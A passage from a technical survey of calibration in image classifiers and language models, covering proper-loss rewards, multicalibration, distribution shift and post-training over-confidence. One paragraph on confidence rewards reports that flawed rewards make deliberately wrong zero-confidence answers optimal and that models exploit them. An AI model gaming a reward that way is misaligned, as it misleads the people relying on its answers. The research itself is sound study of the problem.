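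Ordinary augmentation, such as cropping or flipping images, does not change the labels but makes the training set harder to memorise, so it should improve calibration by narrowing the error gap. Mixup blends both the images and their labels, and blending the labels lowers confidence directly. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) describes mixup's predictions as tending to be under-confident, and *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) finds that mixup's benefit depends on how strongly it mixes the images.

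Morosini and colleagues added two penalties to the log loss, one for predictions that change when an adversary slightly alters the image, and one for margins that change quickly as the image changes. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with the optimiser Muon, the penalties cut the test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019 and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.7%. The choice of optimiser mattered about as much. With plain log loss, SGD gave an ECE of 0.081 and an accuracy of 75.2%, while sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes do not raise the loss much, gave an ECE of 0.020 and an accuracy of 85.0%.

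All these methods require retraining the network, and Huang and colleagues note that changes made for the sake of calibration can reduce accuracy.

### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements give no single answer to how well calibrated vision models are. Hekler and colleagues compared three newer ImageNet models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to detect eye disease, including DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images. Some of their results were:

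| Model and test data | ECE | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| DINOv2, retinal images from the same source as the training data | 0.114 | 0.072 |
| DINOv2, retinal images from another source | 0.174 | 0.142 |

The ImageNet models used temperature scaling, and DINOv2 used isotonic regression. The ViT's ECE is more than twice the values Minderer and colleagues reported for that architecture, so models with the same architecture can differ in calibration.

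ConvNeXt is the hardest case for the generalisation-gap account because it is under-confident. If it is under-confident at every confidence level, its average confidence is about 77%, compared with an accuracy of 86%. If its training ECE were near zero, confidence would have to drop 9 percentage points more than accuracy from training to test images. The training ECE is probably not near zero, because heavy regularisation also lowers confidence on the training images. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 would by itself reduce an average confidence of 86% by about 9 points. Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining data and regularisation as possible causes, but they did not separate them or measure training ECE.

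Minderer and colleagues found that pretraining on more images improved accuracy but not calibration. This result is less of a problem for the account, because the error gap is only an upper limit on the calibration gap, so shrinking it need not improve calibration. Under this limit, a ViT with a test error of 11.8% could have an ECE of up to about 0.118, but its measured ECE was 0.017. Temperature scaling also removes most of the over-confidence that a large error gap would produce, so ECEs measured after it are a weak test of the account.

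The advantage of architectures without convolutions has not carried over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four architectures on four medical data sets, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans. ResNet and ConvNeXt, which use convolutions, were consistently more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT.

Vision-language models, which generate text answers to questions about images, can state their confidence in words. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found these stated confidences systematically too high, though less so for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than for the other models it tested. A stated confidence is part of the generated answer, not a softmax probability for that answer, so the results on log loss do not apply to it directly.

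## Language models, from next-token likelihood to calibrated answers

The most over-confident image classifiers had trained on the same images many times. Language models also learn by maximum likelihood, but from so much text that they see most of it only once or a few times. Their training and test losses therefore stay close, which removes a main source of the over-confidence seen in the image experiments. Developers then train the model further to make it an assistant, and much of this later training does not maximise likelihood.

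### One pass through the text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining minimises the average log loss on the token that follows. The log loss of a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so pretraining is also maximum likelihood for passages.

Training on text the model has never seen reduces the population loss, not just the training loss, as in the experiment with fresh images. Some repetition does little harm if developers monitor it. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, developers of language models watch the validation loss closely and stop training before it rises.

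A language model trained on fresh text still differs from the true distribution because approximation and optimisation errors remain. Suppose its excess log loss is 0.1 nats per token (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). By Pinsker's inequality, the average total-variation error is then at most √0.05, or about 0.22, where total-variation error is the largest error in the probability of any set of next tokens. The bound is weaker for whole answers because the excess loss adds up over tokens. At 20 tokens the excess is 2 nats and the bound reaches 1, the maximum possible error, so it rules nothing out. The true loss of natural text is unknown, so nobody can check the figure of 0.1.

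### Miscalibration as a slope of the loss

The local-optimality argument doesn't need the excess loss to be small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a simple version for a base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining. Let p(x) be the true probability of a text x and p̂(x) the model's. Choose a threshold, and let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above it. The miscalibration at this threshold is

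δ = | p̂(A) − p(A) |

Here p̂(A) is the share of the model's generated texts that fall in A, and p(A) is the share of real texts that do. We can estimate δ by sampling both kinds of text and counting how many of each fall in A.

Now multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s, and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to 1. The expected log loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) p̂(A))

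The slope of the loss at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), so δ is the absolute value of the slope. If δ is not zero, some rescaling lowers the loss.

Suppose we multiply the model's probability of each text in a set A by s, then renormalize. The best s makes the model's probability of A correct and lowers the expected log loss by KL(p(A), p̂(A)) nats per text. For example, if 70% of the model's texts fall in A but only 60% of real texts do, the best s is 0.64, and it lowers the loss by 0.023 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the reduction is at least 2δ², where δ is the gap between p(A) and p̂(A). So if rescaling the trained model this way can lower its loss by at most ε nats, δ is at most √(ε/2).

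However, the saving is only 0.023 nats, or about 0.00002 nats per token over a text of 1,000 tokens, so training could easily fail to achieve it.

The same paper uses δ to show that a calibrated base model must sometimes state falsehoods. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't seen. For such facts, the error rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, minus δ and small corrections. With a share of 20%, 100 million training examples, and 364 wrong answers per question, this lower bound is about 18% minus δ. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because real text usually contains an answer.

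### From tokens to answers

For a multiple-choice question, the whole answer can be one token, so calibrated next-token probabilities give calibrated answers. But the answer to an open question can be worded in several ways. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of the first token "The" doesn't measure the model's confidence in the city.

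In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, the researchers sample 50 answers to each question from the model's unmodified probabilities and group them by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. In a semantically calibrated model, for example, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

Their explanation applies the link between calibration and loss-reducing corrections to this confidence. Suppose the most common answer has a 70% share but is right only 60% of the time. By the same calculation as before, multiplying the probability of every phrasing of that answer by 0.64 would reduce the loss by 0.023 nats per question.

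A language model has to make this correction one token at a time. Let g be the probability, after a given token, that the finished answer will belong to the largest group. Multiplying that group by s changes the next-token probabilities as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × (1 + (s − 1) g)

If the first token is "Paris", g is close to 1 and the probability falls. If it is "Rome", g is close to 0 and the probability rises after rescaling. If it is "The", g is still about 0.7 and the probability hardly changes, because the correction comes later in the sentence. The correction is simple if the model can compute g at every step, including before the first token.

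The paper proves this last claim in the sense that a small circuit can compute the new probabilities from the old ones and g. It does not prove that training would find the circuit, but assumes that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. The paper therefore predicts that a base model is semantically calibrated on questions where the model can easily predict the distribution of its own answers before writing them, whether or not those answers are correct.

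The researchers tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, in over 650 experiments on two sets each of maths problems and factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models given further training were often miscalibrated, usually over-confident.

Base models became under-confident on maths when they wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought). A model usually cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem, so the mechanism no longer applies. On the easier maths set, the most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples.

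### Prediction or explanation after the fact

How far these results confirm the theory is debatable. Researchers already knew that base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and Błasiok and colleagues cited this as a reason for developing the theory. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* acknowledges that earlier work had made versions of its predictions. Two of these predictions, about reward training and chain-of-thought, are also hard to refute, because the theory gives no reason to expect calibration in those cases but doesn't rule it out. Nor does it predict whether the error will be over-confidence or under-confidence.

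The results on model size are better evidence for the local optimality explanation, which does not predict that larger models will be better calibrated. Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, although small models generally have a higher log loss. If calibration came only from being close to the true distribution, the larger models should have been better calibrated.

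The researchers also tested the mechanism directly by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of each model's answers. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was well calibrated. The add-on's predictions are scored without using the correct answers, so this relationship was not guaranteed. But the test covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style on one set of maths problems, and nearly all the badly calibrated combinations used chain-of-thought. The correlation may therefore reflect some other effect of chain-of-thought. A stronger test would be to keep training one base model on repeated text until its validation loss rose, and check whether its semantic calibration worsened then.

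### What post-training changes

Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning on example conversations, which still minimises log loss. Developers then often train the model to produce answers that people prefer, or reward it when a program verifies that its answer is correct. Neither objective rewards the model for giving each answer its true probability. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model maximises its average reward by always giving answer A. Its semantic confidence is then 100%, but it is right only 60% of the time.

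OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints the report's calibration plots.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral-7B to separate two of the stages. The base model and the version fine-tuned on conversations were better calibrated than the version that also had direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

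Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. They also ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat format, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. The binned ECEs of the answer probabilities were:

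| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. The chat format slightly increased the calibration error. These ECEs cover the probabilities of all four options, so they are not directly comparable with the top-class ECEs of image classifiers. The comparison treats post-training as a whole, so it cannot show which stage worsened calibration.

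### Confidence stated in words

Users of a commercial model often can't see its probabilities, but they can ask it how confident it is. The results on log loss do not apply directly to the number it writes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for a percentage for each of the four options in turn. The ECE was between 0.17 and 0.52 for base models and between 0.41 and 0.71 for post-trained models in the chat format. Always stating 100% would give an ECE of 0.75, because three of the four options are wrong.

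The models' stated confidence in an answer was also 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own than when the user supplied it. Presenting the model's answer as the user's lowered the ECE of the stated percentages by an average of 0.18, without retraining.

Post-training may leave the underlying information intact, so the over-confidence could come partly from a failure to express it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found directions in the internal activity of base models that correspond to stated confidence. Adding these directions to the internal activity of the post-trained versions also changed their stated confidence in all three model families tested.

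Measurements of commercial models in 2026 vary widely:

- On proof exercises, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found the lowest ECEs for GPT-5.2 (0.12), Gemini 3.1 (0.12) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.13). At the highest confidence level the error was only 0.008 for GPT-5.2, but 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.
- In July, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that.
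- In September, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In one condition, 123 such answers had an average confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9%. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, which is more than four standard errors. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over more confidence levels.

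The Brier score includes refinement loss, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. But 200 questions are too few for a reliable ECE. With ten bins and σ = 0.4, the noise formula gives an ECE of about 0.07 even for a perfectly calibrated model. Claude Opus 4.6 was under-confident on all four types of question, so over-confidence was not universal.

### Does training for correctness make stated confidence worse?

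Training a model with a reward for correct answers can lower its ECE without improving its stated confidence. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on maths problems. Its ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.199, while its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 70.6%. If the model was over-confident at every confidence level, as these large gaps suggest, its average stated confidence was about 91% both before and after training, and the ECE fell because accuracy rose.

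In a different test of the same model, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that a similar reward increased the model's confidence during training, and its calibration error on a mathematics competition rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The change in ECE thus depends on whether confidence or accuracy grows faster. Neither reward penalises confident mistakes.

### Proper losses as rewards

The obvious remedy is to reward calibration as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer, and use the reward

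C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper loss has this second property. With squared error alone, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p), so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns the maximum. Adding the correctness reward to log loss does not solve the problem, because the best expected reward is then p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is between 0 and about 0.65. On such a question, a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero would earn more than an honest attempt. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) characterises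 the rewards that avoid this incentive and shows that models exploit flawed rewards on some questions in practical data sets.

The same reward also follows from a proposal for grading tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers only as right or wrong, which favours guessing over "I don't know". It suggests giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so that answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right exceeds t. Tan and colleagues prove that combining such scores over all thresholds gives a reward that favours both accuracy and calibration. Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) gives exactly the reward of Damani and colleagues.

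Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and then tested it there and on six other data sets:

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other data sets, accuracy | Other data sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
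| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, the ECE equalled the error rate in both settings, as it would for a model that always states 100%. The combined reward nearly eliminated the ECE on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other data sets it halved the ECE to 0.21, which is still large. Calibration learned on one kind of question therefore carries over only partly to others. In a separate experiment on maths, the combined reward gave an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for correctness alone.

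The improvement was smaller when Fan and colleagues applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B. On maths, the ECE was 0.159 instead of 0.199, and accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.2%. They attribute part of the problem to writing the confidence as text, because models then use only a few different numbers. Their own method calculates the confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains it directly on squared error. In one training run, this lowered the ECE on maths to 0.094.

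However, their training target is only partly proper. It averages each answer's outcome with the model's success rate over eight attempts at the same question. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right but the model's overall success rate on that question is 50%, the best confidence under this target is about 73%. The averaging makes the target less noisy but pulls confidence towards the model's average success rate on the question.

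*SanSi* (2026) trains a model that chooses among fixed options, and obtains a proper loss by changing the reward itself. It subtracts the probability that the model gave to the chosen option from the usual reward of 1 or 0. If the model gives option k a probability p_k, and d_k is its target probability, the average training step follows

Σ_k (d_k − p_k) ∇p_k = −∇ ½ Σ_k (p_k − d_k)²

which is the direction that lowers the squared error fastest. In three training runs, this gave ECEs of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training, with accuracies within about one percentage point. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce calibrated probabilities if its reward corresponds to a proper loss.

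## What a small calibration error does not guarantee

Calibration error is an average over one distribution, so a model with a small calibration error can still make large errors on individual inputs, in subgroups, in rare but important predictions, and on data from other distributions.

### A single prediction

Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for a set of patients, half with a true probability of 0.5 and half with 0.9. The event happens for 70% of them, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated, yet each one is off by 0.2. If a treatment is worthwhile only above a probability of 0.8, nobody would get it based on these predictions, although half the patients should. Recalibration can't help, because it changes every prediction of 0.7 in the same way. The error shows up only as refinement loss, which is 0.102 nats here. Clarté and colleagues found that even well-specified logistic regression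 can give the same prediction to cases whose true probabilities vary widely.

*Beyond calibration* shows how to detect part of the spread. The method divides inputs with similar predictions into regions and compares how often the event happens in each. If the frequency is 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another, the true probabilities must vary at least that much. The method can't detect variation inside a region, so it gives only a lower bound on the refinement loss. *Beyond calibration* reports variation between regions in pretrained vision and language models, especially on data that differed from the training data.

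Without assumptions about how the true probability varies across inputs, no amount of data can determine it precisely for a single input. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied methods that output an interval for each new input and guarantee that the interval contains the true probability at least 90% of the time, whatever the distribution.

Comparing two populations shows why such intervals must be wide. In one, every input has a true probability of 0.5. In the other, a fair coin flip has permanently set each input's true probability to either s or 1 − s. If no input appears twice, data from the two populations look the same, so the method produces the same intervals for both. To be valid in the second population, the intervals must contain s and 1 − s at rates that average at least 90%. This is true for every s, so the average length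 of the intervals is at least 0.9, however large n is.

For a population like the patients above, Barber's formula gives a minimum average length of 0.625. This limit does not apply to the guarantees for histogram binning, because they concern only the average within a bin.

If f∗ is assumed to be smooth, the intervals can shrink as the sample size n grows, but only slowly. When f∗ has limited slope and there are ten input variables, the best rate is n^(−1/12). The intervals can also shrink if inputs repeat often enough. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that this can happen even when there are more distinct inputs than examples, but not when the number of distinct inputs is far above n². For 1,000 examples, n² is a million, and the number of possible images is far larger.

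### Subgroups

A model can have zero overall calibration error and still be wrong for every group of patients. For example, if half the patients come from each of two hospitals, the model could be over-confident by 0.2 at one and under-confident by 0.2 at the other, and the errors could cancel. Finding such errors requires checking each group separately, which takes more data.

Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, calculated how much. They look at every combination of a group and a range of predictions, and ignore combinations that are too rare. The group must make up at least a share γ of the population, and at least a share ψ of its members must have predictions in the range. For H models, G groups and ranges of width λ, the measured calibration error is within ε of the true one in every remaining combination, with probability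 at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is of order

(1 / (ε²γψ)) × ln(GH / (δλ))

The first factor arises because estimating a frequency to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples, and the smallest combination may hold only a share γψ of the data. For ε = 0.05, γ = 0.05 and ψ = 0.1, we need 400 examples in a combination that holds 0.5% of the data, or 80,000 in total. For a single fixed model with 100 groups, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm multiplies this by about 10. Going from 100 to 10,000 groups adds only 4.6 to the logarithm. Small groups increase the number of examples needed much more, because the first factor is proportional to 1/γ.

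Shabat and colleagues also cover infinite model classes, where a measure of complexity replaces ln H and the required sample size grows as 1/ψ². Unlike the bound from excess log loss, these results do not require a well-specified model. But they only guarantee that the measured error is close to the true error, and both could be large.

Learning a model that is calibrated in every group can take more examples than checking one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) sums each group's errors over all predicted values, weights the total by the group's size, and takes the worst group. Plain calibration to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, because a constant predictor is enough. Calibration in every group takes on the order of 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, that is a million examples instead of ten thousand,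 ignoring constants.

The proof constructs a problem with about 1/ε distinct inputs whose true probabilities rise in small steps. The groups are chosen so that errors on different inputs cannot cancel. The model must estimate about 1/ε separate probabilities, each to within about ε, and each estimate takes about 1/ε² examples, for a total of about 1/ε³. With a fixed number of groups, the number of examples needed falls back to about 1/ε², because G groups divide the inputs into at most 2^G cells (1,024 for ten groups) and the model can predict the event frequency in each. Large networks can also reach multicalibration by minimising loss, but that guarantee is weak for small groups.

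### Rare and costly errors

A CE of 0.02 allows a gap of 0.2 on a tenth of the inputs, or 0.5 on 4% of them, if the other predictions are exact. A bound derived from excess log loss rules out some such cases. It guarantees a CE of at most 0.02 only if the excess is at most 0.0008, which also limits the average squared gap to 0.0004. The average gap on any tenth of the inputs is then at most 0.063, but it can still reach 0.2 on 1% of them.

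CE is especially uninformative about predictions near 0 or 1. Suppose a classifier predicts an event with probability 0.001 on a tenth of the inputs, but the event happens on 2% of those inputs. The event is 20 times as common as predicted, but this adds only 0.0019 to CE. It adds 0.0041 to the excess log loss, so log loss is the better guide here.

Such an error is hard to measure directly. With 15 equal-width bins, predictions of 0.001 and 0.06 share a bin. Even if 1,500 test inputs with a prediction of 0.001 had their own bin and no events occurred, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event frequency would be about 0.2%. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) makes the related point that, for forecasts of extreme events, the usual definitions of calibration do not in general imply calibration in the tail.

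### Data from a different distribution

The bounds in earlier sections assume that new data come from the same distribution as the old data. Suppose the hospital whose patients have a true probability of 0.5 grows until it supplies 80% of the patients with a prediction of 0.7. The event now happens for 58% of these patients, and the calibration gap rises from 0 to 0.12, although no patient's true probability has changed. The true probabilities f∗ would have stayed calibrated, but a model with refinement loss is calibrated only for a particular mix of inputs.

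Hekler and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure. ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the three older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three newer ones. Both changes occurred because the shift lowered accuracy more than confidence, which made the over-confident models worse calibrated and partly corrected the under-confident ones. The newer models' improvement seems to come from their training rather than their architecture, because after fine-tuning on skin images, ConvNeXt and BEiT also became worse calibrated as image corruption increased their error rates.

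Recalibrating a model on the original data can increase its calibration error on corrupted data. For EVA, one of the newer models, temperature scaling raised the ECE on corrupted images by 0.018 at the fourth of five severity levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. Presumably the scaling corrected an under-confidence that the corruption had already removed.

Larger shifts can increase calibration error far more. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECEs above 0.55 for ImageNet models on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. The paper's method, designed for shifts of this kind, often brought the ECE below 0.15, which is still a large error.

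In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a change of medical scanner or geographic location. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. For single models, the most reliable correction was to add unrelated texture images to the recalibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, but this often worsened calibration on the original distribution. One plausible reason is that the textures lower confidence everywhere, which helps only where the model would otherwise be over-confident.

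The calibration of language models also depends on the test. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercial models were most over-confident on hard tests and substantially under-confident on easy ones. A model could therefore look calibrated on a mixture of hard and easy questions when it is calibrated on neither. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted its corrections on maths questions in some languages and tested them in others. The average ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for uncorrected token probabilities, but the method's theoretical guarantee does not hold when the languages differ.

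### Inputs far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence can approach 1 where there are no data at all. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. From some point on, αx stays in one region, where the logit of class k is

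α (v_k · x) + a_k

for some fixed vector v_k and constant a_k. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of the others by an amount proportional to α, so its probability tends to 1. This happens for almost every direction x, as long as no two classes have the same v_k in that region.

Temperature scaling can't prevent it. Halving all the logits only means that α has to be about twice as large to reach the same confidence. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a limited range, but the experiments show high confidence on meaningless images too. Hein and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, and again with an added penalty for confidence on noise, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. The average confidence was:

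| Input | Usual training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |

Training with noise did not increase the test error, and it lowered confidence on noise to about 0.1, the minimum possible with ten classes. It did not change confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10. The theorem still applies to the retrained network. When Hein and colleagues multiplied random images by a factor α, retraining raised the median α needed for 99.9% confidence only from 8.1 to 45.3.

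*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) changes the architecture by adding an extra class designed to dominate the original classes far from the data, and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes there.

All of this is consistent with a calibration bound, because inputs far from the data have almost no probability under the training distribution and so contribute almost nothing to CE.

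### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a model is calibrated on new data, we can estimate its accuracy there without labels by averaging its confidence. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same network twice with different random seeds and counted how often the two copies predicted different classes. This disagreement rate was close to the test error, so it can also be used to estimate accuracy without labels.

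They explain the match by the calibration of an ensemble, here the collection of all networks that the training procedure might produce. With two classes, consider the inputs for which a share q of these networks chooses class 1. Two random networks disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q). If the ensemble is calibrated, a share q of these inputs really belongs to class 1, and a random network gets those wrong with probability 1 − q. It gets the remaining inputs wrong with probability q. The expected error is

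q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

which equals the disagreement rate. For q = 0.8, both are 0.32. Averaging over q gives the equality for the whole population. With more classes, the argument needs calibrated probabilities for all classes together, not just for the top one.

If the ensemble is not perfectly calibrated, the disagreement rate differs from the error by at most a calibration error summed over the classes. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 training images, networks that differed in both training data and starting weights had an error of 0.336 and a disagreement rate of 0.348, a difference of 0.012 where the bound was 0.044. For networks that differed only in the order of the training images, the difference was 0.033 and the bound was 0.101.

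Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular in practice, because checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and with labels we could measure the error directly. We also can't assume that calibration carries over to new data. They took an ensemble of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10, and on both data sets it got worse as the networks disagreed more. In the extreme case where all the networks make the same mistake, disagreement is zero and the error is 100%.

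Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the premise needs checking. In their tests on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, the equality held approximately for most shifts with pretrained networks, but it failed for some, such as the shift from photographs to sketches. The objection therefore rules out using disagreement as a guarantee under shift, though disagreement can still be a useful estimate.

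### Reading a loose bound

A large upper bound on calibration error is not evidence that a network is miscalibrated. For example, the bound based on parameter counts is useless for Vision Transformers, although some of them are well calibrated. For the same reason, a bound that grows with the number of parameters doesn't show that larger networks are worse calibrated, and we can't tell which of two models has the smaller error by comparing their bounds.

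A measurement is evidence of miscalibration only if a calibrated model would be unlikely to produce it. Examples include a T-Cal rejection, a clearly positive V-ECE, and a clear fall in log loss on fresh data after recalibration.

The 1/ε³ lower bound for multicalibration means that some combinations of distribution and groups require that many examples, while others may need far fewer. Barber's limit applies to every distribution in which inputs never repeat, but only to methods that must be valid without any assumptions.
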